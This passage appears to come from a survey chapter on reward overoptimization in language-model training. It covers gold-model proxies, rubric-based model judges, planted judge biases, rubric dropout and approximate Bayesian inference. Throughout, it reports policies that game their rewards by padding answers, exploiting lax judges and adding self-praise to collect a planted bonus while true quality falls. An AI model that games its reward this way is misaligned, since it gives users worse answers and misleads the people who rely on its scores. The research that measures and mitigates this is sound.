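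Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons, which constrain only the relative probabilities of the two responses compared and leave the probabilities of all other responses open. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. Any policy that gives the first two equally often fits these data perfectly, even if it almost always gives the third, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three training methods shifted probability from the compared responses to others that were absent from the data.

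The accuracy of the implied scores was also a poor predictor of the win rate. The two were almost uncorrelated for DPO and SLiC, and weakly correlated for IPO only because larger models did better on both. Correcting for DPO's well-known length bias did not prevent overoptimization either.

### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

These curves don't account for the gold model's own errors, and Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. For the riddle about the sponge, best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes that let water in and damage vehicles. The gold model scored that sentence 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

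Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested whether a simulated judge produces the same results as people. They ran the same training methods with three sources of preferences. When crowdworkers supplied and evaluated the comparisons, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued. The same happened with a simulated crowd of 13 differently prompted models when the researchers randomly reversed a quarter of the training labels. They saw no overoptimization with a single GPT-4 prompt as the judge, even though this judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

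Their proposed explanation is that people label inconsistently, which makes reward models trained on human labels less accurate. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-4. An experiment with a very consistent gold model could therefore overstate how long developers can safely optimize when they use human labels. Overoptimization can also occur without inconsistency, as it did in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, where the labels were free of noise. Many of their proxies were far smaller than the gold model, which may have had a similar effect.

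Realistic noise improved the simulation but made its labels worse for training. When people judged the trained models against a reference model, the one trained on the noisy simulated crowd won 43 per cent of comparisons, slightly less than before training (44 per cent). The one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50 per cent, and the one trained on human labels won 55 per cent.

The measured gap will also be too small if the gold model and the proxy share mistakes. This is a risk in the original experiment because both were built on GPT-3 models. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk by using a gold model and proxies from different companies, although different companies' models still learn from much of the same text.

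Shared training can also favour one kind of proxy over another. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes about short stories, and it matched 79 per cent of the votes on new pairs. Smaller judges then learned from its verdicts and supplied the preferences for DPO on the policy's latest stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one comparison, the policy trained with a judge that answered immediately peaked at a rating of 961 points, while the policy trained with a reasoning judge reached 803 and later fell to 501.

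The gold judge also answered immediately and was trained by the same method as the immediate judges, so their advantage may come partly from tendencies they shared with it. Raychev and colleagues say that the ranking depends on their gold judge, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

KL divergence does not measure optimization consistently across methods. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also far more before the reward began to fall. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning each step builds on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence had no effect on the proxy or gold score, since a policy can change its wording without changing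 how its answers are judged. Other changes can add little divergence but affect the scores much more.

A KL budget that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another, and you can't tell which method is safer by comparing the β of the two formulas. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead of against KL. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but peaked at a higher gold score.

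Not every imperfect proxy produces a peak in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward does no harm under best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. The paper also describes earlier theoretical work in which the true reward can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions.

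### Measurements with a known true reward

Some recent experiments use tasks whose true outcome a computer can determine, so they need no gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. The proxy reward rose steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent.

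Almost all of the fall came from missing answers rather than a loss of ability. The share of responses that gave an answer in the required format dropped from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long and the answer had to come at the end, but the trained model usually reached the limit before giving one. Among the roughly 35 responses that did contain an answer, 65.7 per cent were correct, compared with 55.6 per cent before training. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had merely run out of room. Researchers can measure the loss with a known true reward, but they still have to read the responses to find its cause.

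A single measure of true reward can also hide a growing fault. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on scores from a visual reward model and checked the robots' actions against the simulator's state. Overall task success could rise while the number of attempts on the wrong object also rose, which a curve of average success would not have shown.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. In the task, rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A model with 4 billion parameters has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward is high if the explanation cites those features and few others.

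The researchers then trained the model on various faulty versions of this reward. Before training, they measured how often each version preferred the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The model's true reward was 0.731 at the start, and each run lasted 150 steps:

| Reward used in training | Worse explanation preferred | True reward after training (one figure per run) |
|---|---|---|
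| Exact reward | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Ignores unnecessary citations | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features guarantee the decision | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 30.8% | 0.641 |
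| Checks only that the decision is right | 50.4% | 0.714 |

Rewards that mostly preserved the correct order did little harm. The worst results came from large random errors and from a reward that checked whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision. A model can always satisfy that check by citing nearly everything. In one run, the model's explanations came to list eight features when three were responsible. On new decisions in that run, the faulty reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

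The reward that checked only the decision was no better than chance at picking the better explanation, but it did less damage. The model already gave the right decision almost every time, so nearly all its responses received the same score, and it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. This is an extreme case of the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues described.

Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the damage, defined as the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward. The formula multiplies the rate of wrong preferences by the share of steps that changed the model. When this product was the same, overly generous rewards did 2.3 times as much damage as overly harsh ones. The model can exploit overly generous rewards, whereas overly harsh ones mainly waste good examples.

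They then repeated the experiment with different software, a second base model and other training settings. Checking only that the cited features guaranteed the decision did damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and longer training, and none accounted for it. Generous rewards again did more damage than harsh ones, but the constants in the formula changed. So even with an exact true reward, a developer could use the first experiment to predict which rewards would do harm, but not how much harm they would do.

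## Model judges and rubrics in place of human graders

No program can compute the true reward for medical advice or an explanation of a research field, so developers often use a model judge, a language model that grades responses. Many also give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, because people can inspect and change a rubric more easily than a single score for overall quality.

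When a model grades with a rubric, the rubric stands in for overall quality, and the model stands in for a person who would apply the rubric carefully. The rubric may leave out something important, or the model may apply it wrongly, and these faults need different remedies.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

For each criterion, the judge gives a verdict g, which is 1 if the criterion is true of the response and 0 if it is not. Desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The reward is:

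R = (Σ w · g over desirable criteria + Σ |w| · (1 − g) over undesirable criteria) / Σ |w|

Suppose someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle. The rubric has three criteria: the response advises rest and ice (weight 5), it says to see a doctor if the ankle cannot bear weight (weight 3), and it recommends antibiotics (weight −2). A response advises rest and ice, suggests seeing a doctor "if you are worried" and does not mention antibiotics. A careful grader gives it 5 points for rest and ice, 0 for the advice about doctors and 2 for not recommending antibiotics, so it scores 7/10 = 0.7. A lax grader accepts the vague advice about doctors and gives it 1.0.

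Suppose another response fully meets the criterion about doctors but also falsely claims that every sprain heals within three days. Even a perfect grader has to give the response 1.0, because no criterion covers that claim.

If Q is the true quality of a response on the same scale, the total error splits in two:

Q − R^judge = (Q − R^rubric) + (R^rubric − R^judge)

Here R^rubric is the score a perfect grader would give using the rubric, and R^judge is the score the model gives. A better judge reduces only the last bracketed term.

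### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two losses separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model that costs substantially more to run. All other training settings were the same.

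The reference standard was a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any difference between its scores and the training judge's came from the grading, not the rubrics.

To see how much of the policy's apparent progress was real, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the training judge and the panel graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts. Criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one counted as new credits. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the new credits have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 8, the rate is 40 per cent.

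| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that agrees with the panel on 83 per cent of criteria can still have an exploitation rate of 39 per cent, because the two figures have different denominators. Agreement is measured over all criteria, including those that both the judge and the panel reject, while the exploitation rate covers only new credits. GPT-4o-mini also wrongly credited criteria more often than it wrongly rejected them. In science, the rates were 19.8 and 4.4 per cent of all criteria, respectively.

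With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The two scores stayed close together with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points, so using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem.

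They call these rates lower bounds, because a new credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. But requiring unanimity does not remove mistakes that all three share. In a separate test, the researchers compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the runs using GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge may have been correct. This test used other rubrics and responses from older models, so it measures the panel's general competence more than its accuracy in these runs.

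### Recurring grading errors

The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence about the cause of each error, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into groups.

In 36.0 per cent of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only some of a criterion's requirements. For example, the response might name a drug and its dose when the criterion also asked for the daily maximum. In 34.6 per cent, the judge treated the response as stating something it had not stated. In the remaining 29.4 per cent, the judge matched too loosely and accepted a related idea or merely the right topic, as the lax grader did with the advice about doctors.

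The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors come from rubric grading in general and not from the blind spots of one model. The mix may also look similar partly because the same two models described and sorted every error. Clearer instructions seem unlikely to solve the problem, because the grading prompt already told the judges to mark a criterion as unmet if any required part was missing. Splitting each compound criterion into several simple ones might help more, but the researchers did not test this.

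### Two checks on the panel

As an outside check, the researchers tested both medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what it had gained. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level. The decline under the weak judge is therefore not only an artifact of the panel. However, the check still relied on a model, GPT-4.1, to grade the answers against the rubrics.

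The other check needs no judge at all. Mahmoud and colleagues call it the self-internalization gap, and it compares what the policy writes when it can see the rubric with what it would write unaided. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten responses to each test prompt. Then they calculated how probable the same policy would find those responses without the rubric:

Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

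If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is log(0.4 / 0.5), or about −0.22. A value closer to zero means that the policy has learned to answer without the rubric more as it would with it. −Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between answering with the rubric and answering without it.

The measure works only if the policy writes good responses when it is given the rubric, and the panel's scores indicate that it did. Even before training, the model scored 0.75 on the medical prompts when given the rubric. After training, it never scored that high without the rubric. Within each run, the correlation between Δ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, Δ peaked midway through training, at about the same time as the panel's score, while the training judge's score rose almost to the end.

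A developer could therefore use Δ to decide when to stop training. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at Δ's peak lost at most 0.13 per cent of the best panel score across all three policy sizes. Following the training judge's score instead lost 0.45 to 1.81 per cent. Both losses are small because the panel's score mostly levelled off rather than collapsing. Δ needs the rubric, though not a judge, so it cannot detect a decline in anything the rubric leaves out.

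### What the rubric leaves out

To measure that kind of decline, the researchers compared the final policy with the original model, both with and without the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the final policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics. When the same three models graded overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent.

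The judges without rubrics also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7. Training changed the average ratings as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

One possible reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. A model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what the judge had to check. These inclusion criteria held 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria requiring statements to be true or something to be absent held 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Responses became 2.8 times as long and made more factual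 claims, including more false ones.

A more accurate judge cannot remove this incentive. An extra paragraph may satisfy another criterion, while any mistake in it that no criterion covers leaves every g in the formula unchanged, so the policy gains on average by adding material. Adding criteria helps only up to a point, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might be false, misleading or off the subject.

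Replacing the weak judge with the strong one still reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy beat the original on only 37.6 per cent of prompts when the panel graded without rubrics.

The grading without rubrics also used criteria. The judges had instructions to rate conciseness separately and to score a response listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. The two models' responses differed in much this way, so some of the 78.4 per cent may come from the instructions. No people graded the pairs, and some patients might prefer the more complete answer. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss. Mahmoud and colleagues also note that their evidence for the cause is a correlation. They did not train a policy on rubrics with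 more weight on truth and omission, and they ran each setting only once.

### Reading the curves and not the distance between them

All these measurements depend on a stronger judge that may itself be wrong. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to prompts from other benchmarks. The gold judge cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers could afford it only for these occasional tests.

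Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap between the gold judge's score and the training judge's score. If the gold judge is stricter and always gives ten points less, the gap is ten points even when the policy has exploited nothing. A constant difference cannot make the gold score fall while the training judge's score rises, so they treat that divergence as the sign of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting faults in the reward.

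They found this divergence in both fields. For the largest model on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. On prompts like those the medical policy had trained on, the training judge gave it about 98 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

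By the same reasoning, the rise in Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate from 39 to 65 per cent is stronger evidence than either figure alone. The flat rates under their strong judge could reflect a constant disagreement between that judge and the panel.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the argument, which is that a judge's bias may not be constant. If the gold judge gives lower scores to bulleted lists and the policy learns to write more of them, the gold score will fall even if readers do not mind the lists. The researchers therefore also examined which criteria the training judge overcredited and how the responses changed, and found signs of template-like shortcuts. A few trusted human labels on responses from late in training would be a more direct test.

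Rubric dropout, the proposed remedy, removes a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no single criterion reliably contributes to the reward. The training method compares 16 responses to the same prompt with one another, so all 16 must be scored on the same remaining criteria. Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the effect. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5 per cent of the time. Block dropout, a variant that removes similar criteria as a group, improved the gold score further.

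Over steps 400 to 600, 50 per cent dropout raised the largest model's average gold score from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Dropout slowed the decline, but the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. The same rate did not improve the smallest model's score in medicine. Stopping early would have worked better in science, where the run without dropout peaked at 67.5, but a developer would need the gold judge, or a measure such as Δ, to find the peak.

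Dropout also leaves the average incentive roughly unchanged, because each criterion keeps about the same share of the influence over many steps. The random removals mainly add noise for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Dropout can make a shortcut harder to learn, but it doesn't add criteria that the rubric's author forgot.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, several biases in a judge act at once and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward:

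biased score = clean score + α · b

A model judge uses the rubric to give each response a clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and to 0 if it does not. The biased score is the clean score plus a bonus of αb, where α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the biased score while the researchers track the clean score separately.

They tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They tested each on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, with a 4-billion-parameter policy. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the share of high-scoring responses with the feature and the gap between the scores had passed set thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common step.

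Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, but its start ranged from step 68 to step 478. The researchers compared these dates with how often the feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. They used an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one:

| Feature rewarded in the instruction-following runs | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
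|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

When training reinforces good answers, it also makes features associated with them more common, so the policy soon receives the bonus often enough to learn from it. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training initially discouraged it. Six runs is a small sample, but the explanation also fits the two runs without hacking, where the researchers suspect the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time. A short training run can therefore fail to reveal a serious bias in the judge.

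Exploiting the planted bias also made the models worse at their main task. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The harm did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a model judge compares answers to varied requests. The instruction-following policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 there, against 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the same preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

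The experiment measures the planted bias well because the researchers know exactly what they added. It is less informative about natural biases, which may be subtler. The planted bias was a bonus of 0.5, and a clean score above 0.5 already counted as success. The clean score also comes from a model judge, which has its own faults that neither curve would show.

### When the reference is expert opinion

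Unlike medical answers, the research proposals in *TASTE* can't be graded against a list of facts. Baig and colleagues therefore tested how often a model chose the proposal that an experienced AI safety researcher had preferred. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

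A model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 per cent on 92 pairs. Fable 5 scored narrowly above this range, and every other model scored within it. With 19 models tested, one could score above it by luck, and many pairs share a proposal, which makes the scores noisier. However, Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent as it used more reasoning, and improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some further evidence of real ability.

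The human figure is also approximate because, for many pairs, no researcher outside the label's discussion group had rated both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore took one score for each proposal, often from different people, and checked whether the higher score went to the preferred proposal. On the 50 pairs where they could use one researcher's scores for both proposals, they found 83 per cent agreement.

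The comparison also favoured people because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. When a reader raised this, a team member agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage". The proposals may also have been unusually hard for models to tell apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them and filtered them through several rounds of best-of-n, which would have removed many of the weaknesses that a model judge can see.

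The models made some errors because they didn't follow the instructions. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and the rubric told graders not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. The models received this rubric, but when both proposals answered the same question, 42 per cent of their justifications still relied on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5 per cent when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 was right 69 per cent of the time. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

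Examples of the researchers' past choices helped some models and not others. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which may raise agreement with that researcher without improving the models' judgement of new ideas.

Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people, but every model they tested that came out after Fable 5 scored within the range expected from guessing.

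## Approximate inference in place of exact Bayesian updating

Training a policy on a judge's scores makes those scores the goal, whereas an ideal Bayesian overseer would use them only as evidence about what people want. Developers have to approximate the overseer's posterior, which adds inference error to any errors already in the evidence.

### The sums behind a posterior

In inverse reward design, where a robot infers an engineer's goal from the reward function the engineer wrote, the robot has to compare that function with every other one the engineer could have written. If a reward function has ten features, each with one of five weights, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the robot needs to compute a policy for each one. At one second per policy, this takes 113 days. The robot can reuse these policies for every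 candidate goal, but if the true goal could also be any of the 9.8 million functions, the robot still has to add up about 10^14 terms.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The first sums over a sample of possible rewards instead of all of them. The second computes how the robot would behave under the written reward in the world the engineer had in mind, then treats this behaviour as if the engineer had demonstrated it several times. The number of demonstrations increases with the engineer's assumed skill.

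Learning from real demonstrations requires a similar sum, over every movement the person could have made. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, use a small example to show why it matters. A robot has to find out whether a person wants a cup held horizontally (angle s = 0) or vertically (s = π/2), and initially considers both equally likely. The reward is −5(s + 1) if the person wants it horizontal and −(π/2 − s) if they want it vertical. The person then holds the cup horizontally. This demonstration scores −5 under the first goal and −1.57 under the second. If the person is moderately reliable (β = 1 in their model), the robot's conclusion depends heavily on how it treats the sum:

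| Treatment of the normalizing sum | Belief that the person wants the cup horizontal |
|---|---|
| Calculated exactly | 95% |
| Replaced by its largest term | 83% |
| Ignored | 3% |

A robot that ignores the sum learns the opposite of what the person showed it. It compares −5 with −1.57 without accounting for the fact that −5 is the best possible score under the first goal and −1.57 is the worst possible under the second. Replacing the sum with its largest term is more accurate when people are more reliable, and estimating it by random sampling is more accurate with more samples. In simulations and user studies, a newer sampling method that Hoegerman and Losey adapted from statistics recovered people's goals more accurately than these shortcuts.

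Assistance games are harder still. In the original definition, from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the person and the robot receive the same reward, so the person has a reason to teach the robot, and the meaning of an action depends on what the person would have done with a different goal. An exact solver has to consider every rule that assigns an action to each possible goal. By the formula in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), four actions and 15 goals give 4^15 rules, or about 1.07 billion, for a single step. Later research reduced the computation exponentially, but according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a robot still cannot do the planning while working with someone.

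### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

A common alternative is variational inference, which approximates the posterior with the closest member of a family of simple distributions. Searching for that member in every new case is slow, so amortized inference trains a network to output a member of the family directly. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) separates the error due to the family from the error due to the network.

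Let x be the evidence, z the hidden quantity (such as a person's goal) and q an approximate posterior. Bayes' rule gives log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z | x). Adding and subtracting log q(z), then averaging over q, gives:

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + KL(q ‖ p(z | x))

The first term on the right, called the evidence lower bound or L[q], can be estimated without knowing the posterior. The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising L[q] by some amount lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. If q\* is the best member of the family and q_net is the network's output, then:

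KL(q_net ‖ p(z | x)) = (log p(x) − L[q\*]) + (L[q\*] − L[q_net])

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which exists because the family is too simple and would remain even if the search were perfect. The second is the amortization gap, which arises because the network does not find the best member of the family.

Suppose a traveller's choices imply a 40 per cent probability that they care about both the duration of a flight and the number of stops, 40 per cent that they care about neither, and 10 per cent for each preference alone. A family of distributions that treats the two preferences as independent cannot represent this correlation. Its best member gives each preference a probability of 50 per cent, which leaves an approximation gap of 0.223 nats. If the network outputs 70 per cent for duration and 50 per cent for stops, the total divergence is 0.305 nats, so the amortization gap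 is 0.082 nats. A richer family would reduce the approximation gap, and a better network or a separate search for this traveller would reduce the amortization gap.

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, models that generate images from hidden variables and use a second network, the encoder, to infer those variables from an image. With a family that treats the hidden variables as independent, the gaps in nats were:

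| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The network's share of the error grew as the images became harder to model. A more flexible family reduced the approximation gap for photographs to 1.60, but the amortization gap was 42.12. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap for clothing from 4.22 to 3.09. These totals may be slightly too low, because the researchers did not know the exact value of log p(x) and used the higher of two lower bounds instead. Checks on simulated data suggested an error of about 0.1 nats for digits and clothing and 1 nat for photographs.

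The approximation gaps are small partly because the image generator trains together with its encoder and learns to have posteriors that the simple family can fit. Training the digit model with the flexible family instead increased the gap between the posterior and the best simple distribution from 1.43 to 24.6 nats. An overseer cannot expect training to shrink the gap in the same way, because people's goals do not change to suit an inference network.

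### Errors that more evidence may not remove

Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, calculates how quickly such errors shrink. A Gaussian process predicts a curve from noisy measurements and gives an exact uncertainty at every point. Its cost grows with the cube of the number of measurements, n, so twice as many take eight times as long. A neural process is a network that reads each measurement once, averages the features it extracts and predicts the curve from the average, so its cost grows only in proportion to n. For a simplified class of these networks, Young bounds the KL divergence between the exact prediction and the network's, and traces it to three sources:

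| Source of error | Cause | How it shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Label contamination | The network's uncertainty depends on the measured values, but the exact uncertainty depends only on where the measurements were made | Part shrinks as 1/n, and part does not shrink |
| Information bottleneck | The network summarizes all the measurements in d numbers | The error from omitted detail falls exponentially or faster in d for very smooth curves of one variable, and as a power of d for rougher ones |
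| Amortization | One network, working from averages, serves every dataset | As 1/n, or as 1/n² if the network also averages products of features |

In the simplest case, the amortization gap approaches 1/(8n) nats for n measurements, which is 0.00125 nats for 100 measurements. The gap arises because the network averages features of the measurements, which discards information. In one of Young's examples, measurements at 0.10 and 0.90 have the same average feature as measurements at 0.45 and 0.55. The exact posterior variance is 0.30 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second, but the network has to give the same answer for both. Also averaging the products of features preserves the difference between the pairs. In a test with 500 measurements, this reduced the gap from 0.0014 to 0.000028.

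Taking more measurements does not remove label contamination. Young repeatedly changed the measured values while keeping their locations fixed, and recorded how much a trained network's stated uncertainty varied. The part due to measurement noise fell from 0.015 with five measurements to 0.0008 with 1,000, but the rest stayed near 0.21. Computing uncertainty from the locations alone would remove the contamination, but Young recommends this only when the data come from a known Gaussian process. If the network also has to infer what kind of curve produced the data, the measured values may contain useful information about uncertainty. Inferring a person's goals is probably closer to the case where the kind of curve is unknown, since surprising behaviour should make an overseer less confident.

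An amortized posterior can also fail to reflect some of the evidence. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff et al., 2026) studies systems in which one network summarizes the data and another turns the summary into a posterior. If part of the summary is uninformative early in training, the second network learns not to use that part. The first network then receives almost no signal to improve it, so the posterior for some parameters stays at the prior.

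Calibration checks can miss this failure because the prior is perfectly calibrated. If 10 per cent of travellers hate early flights, a network that always reports 10 per cent is right on average but has learned nothing about any individual traveller. Olischläger and colleagues instead look for the combination of parameters that the summary represents worst. A low correlation for that combination shows that the summary is at fault. Training part of the summary to predict the parameters directly closed the gap in all but one of their case studies.

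Even the reference standard may be approximate. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that converges on the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. When estimating the mean of a 100-dimensional normal distribution, their prediction errors were nearly the same (102.5 for the best networks and 102.4 for the sampler). In a regression with 100 inputs, the sampler's error was 18.7 and the best network's was 28.7. But in a classification task with 100 inputs, the best network was right 68.7 per cent of the time and the sampler 62.1 per cent. The sampler may not have converged, or a less exact posterior may have predicted better on this task.

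### KL-penalized training as inference

RLHF contains an inference problem of the same kind. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, which reweights the original policy by e^(reward/β), is called the tilted distribution:

π\*(y) = π_base(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* shows that training searches for an approximation to π\*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · [log π\*(y) − log π_base(y) + log Z]. Substituting this into the training objective gives:

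E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on the policy π, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the policy's divergence from π\*. This is variational inference, where the variational family is the set of distributions the language model can represent. The paper argues that the Bayesian view is useful because it separates two failures: choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly.

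No developer can compute Z for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing even one token from the tilted distribution requires a sum over every way the response could continue.

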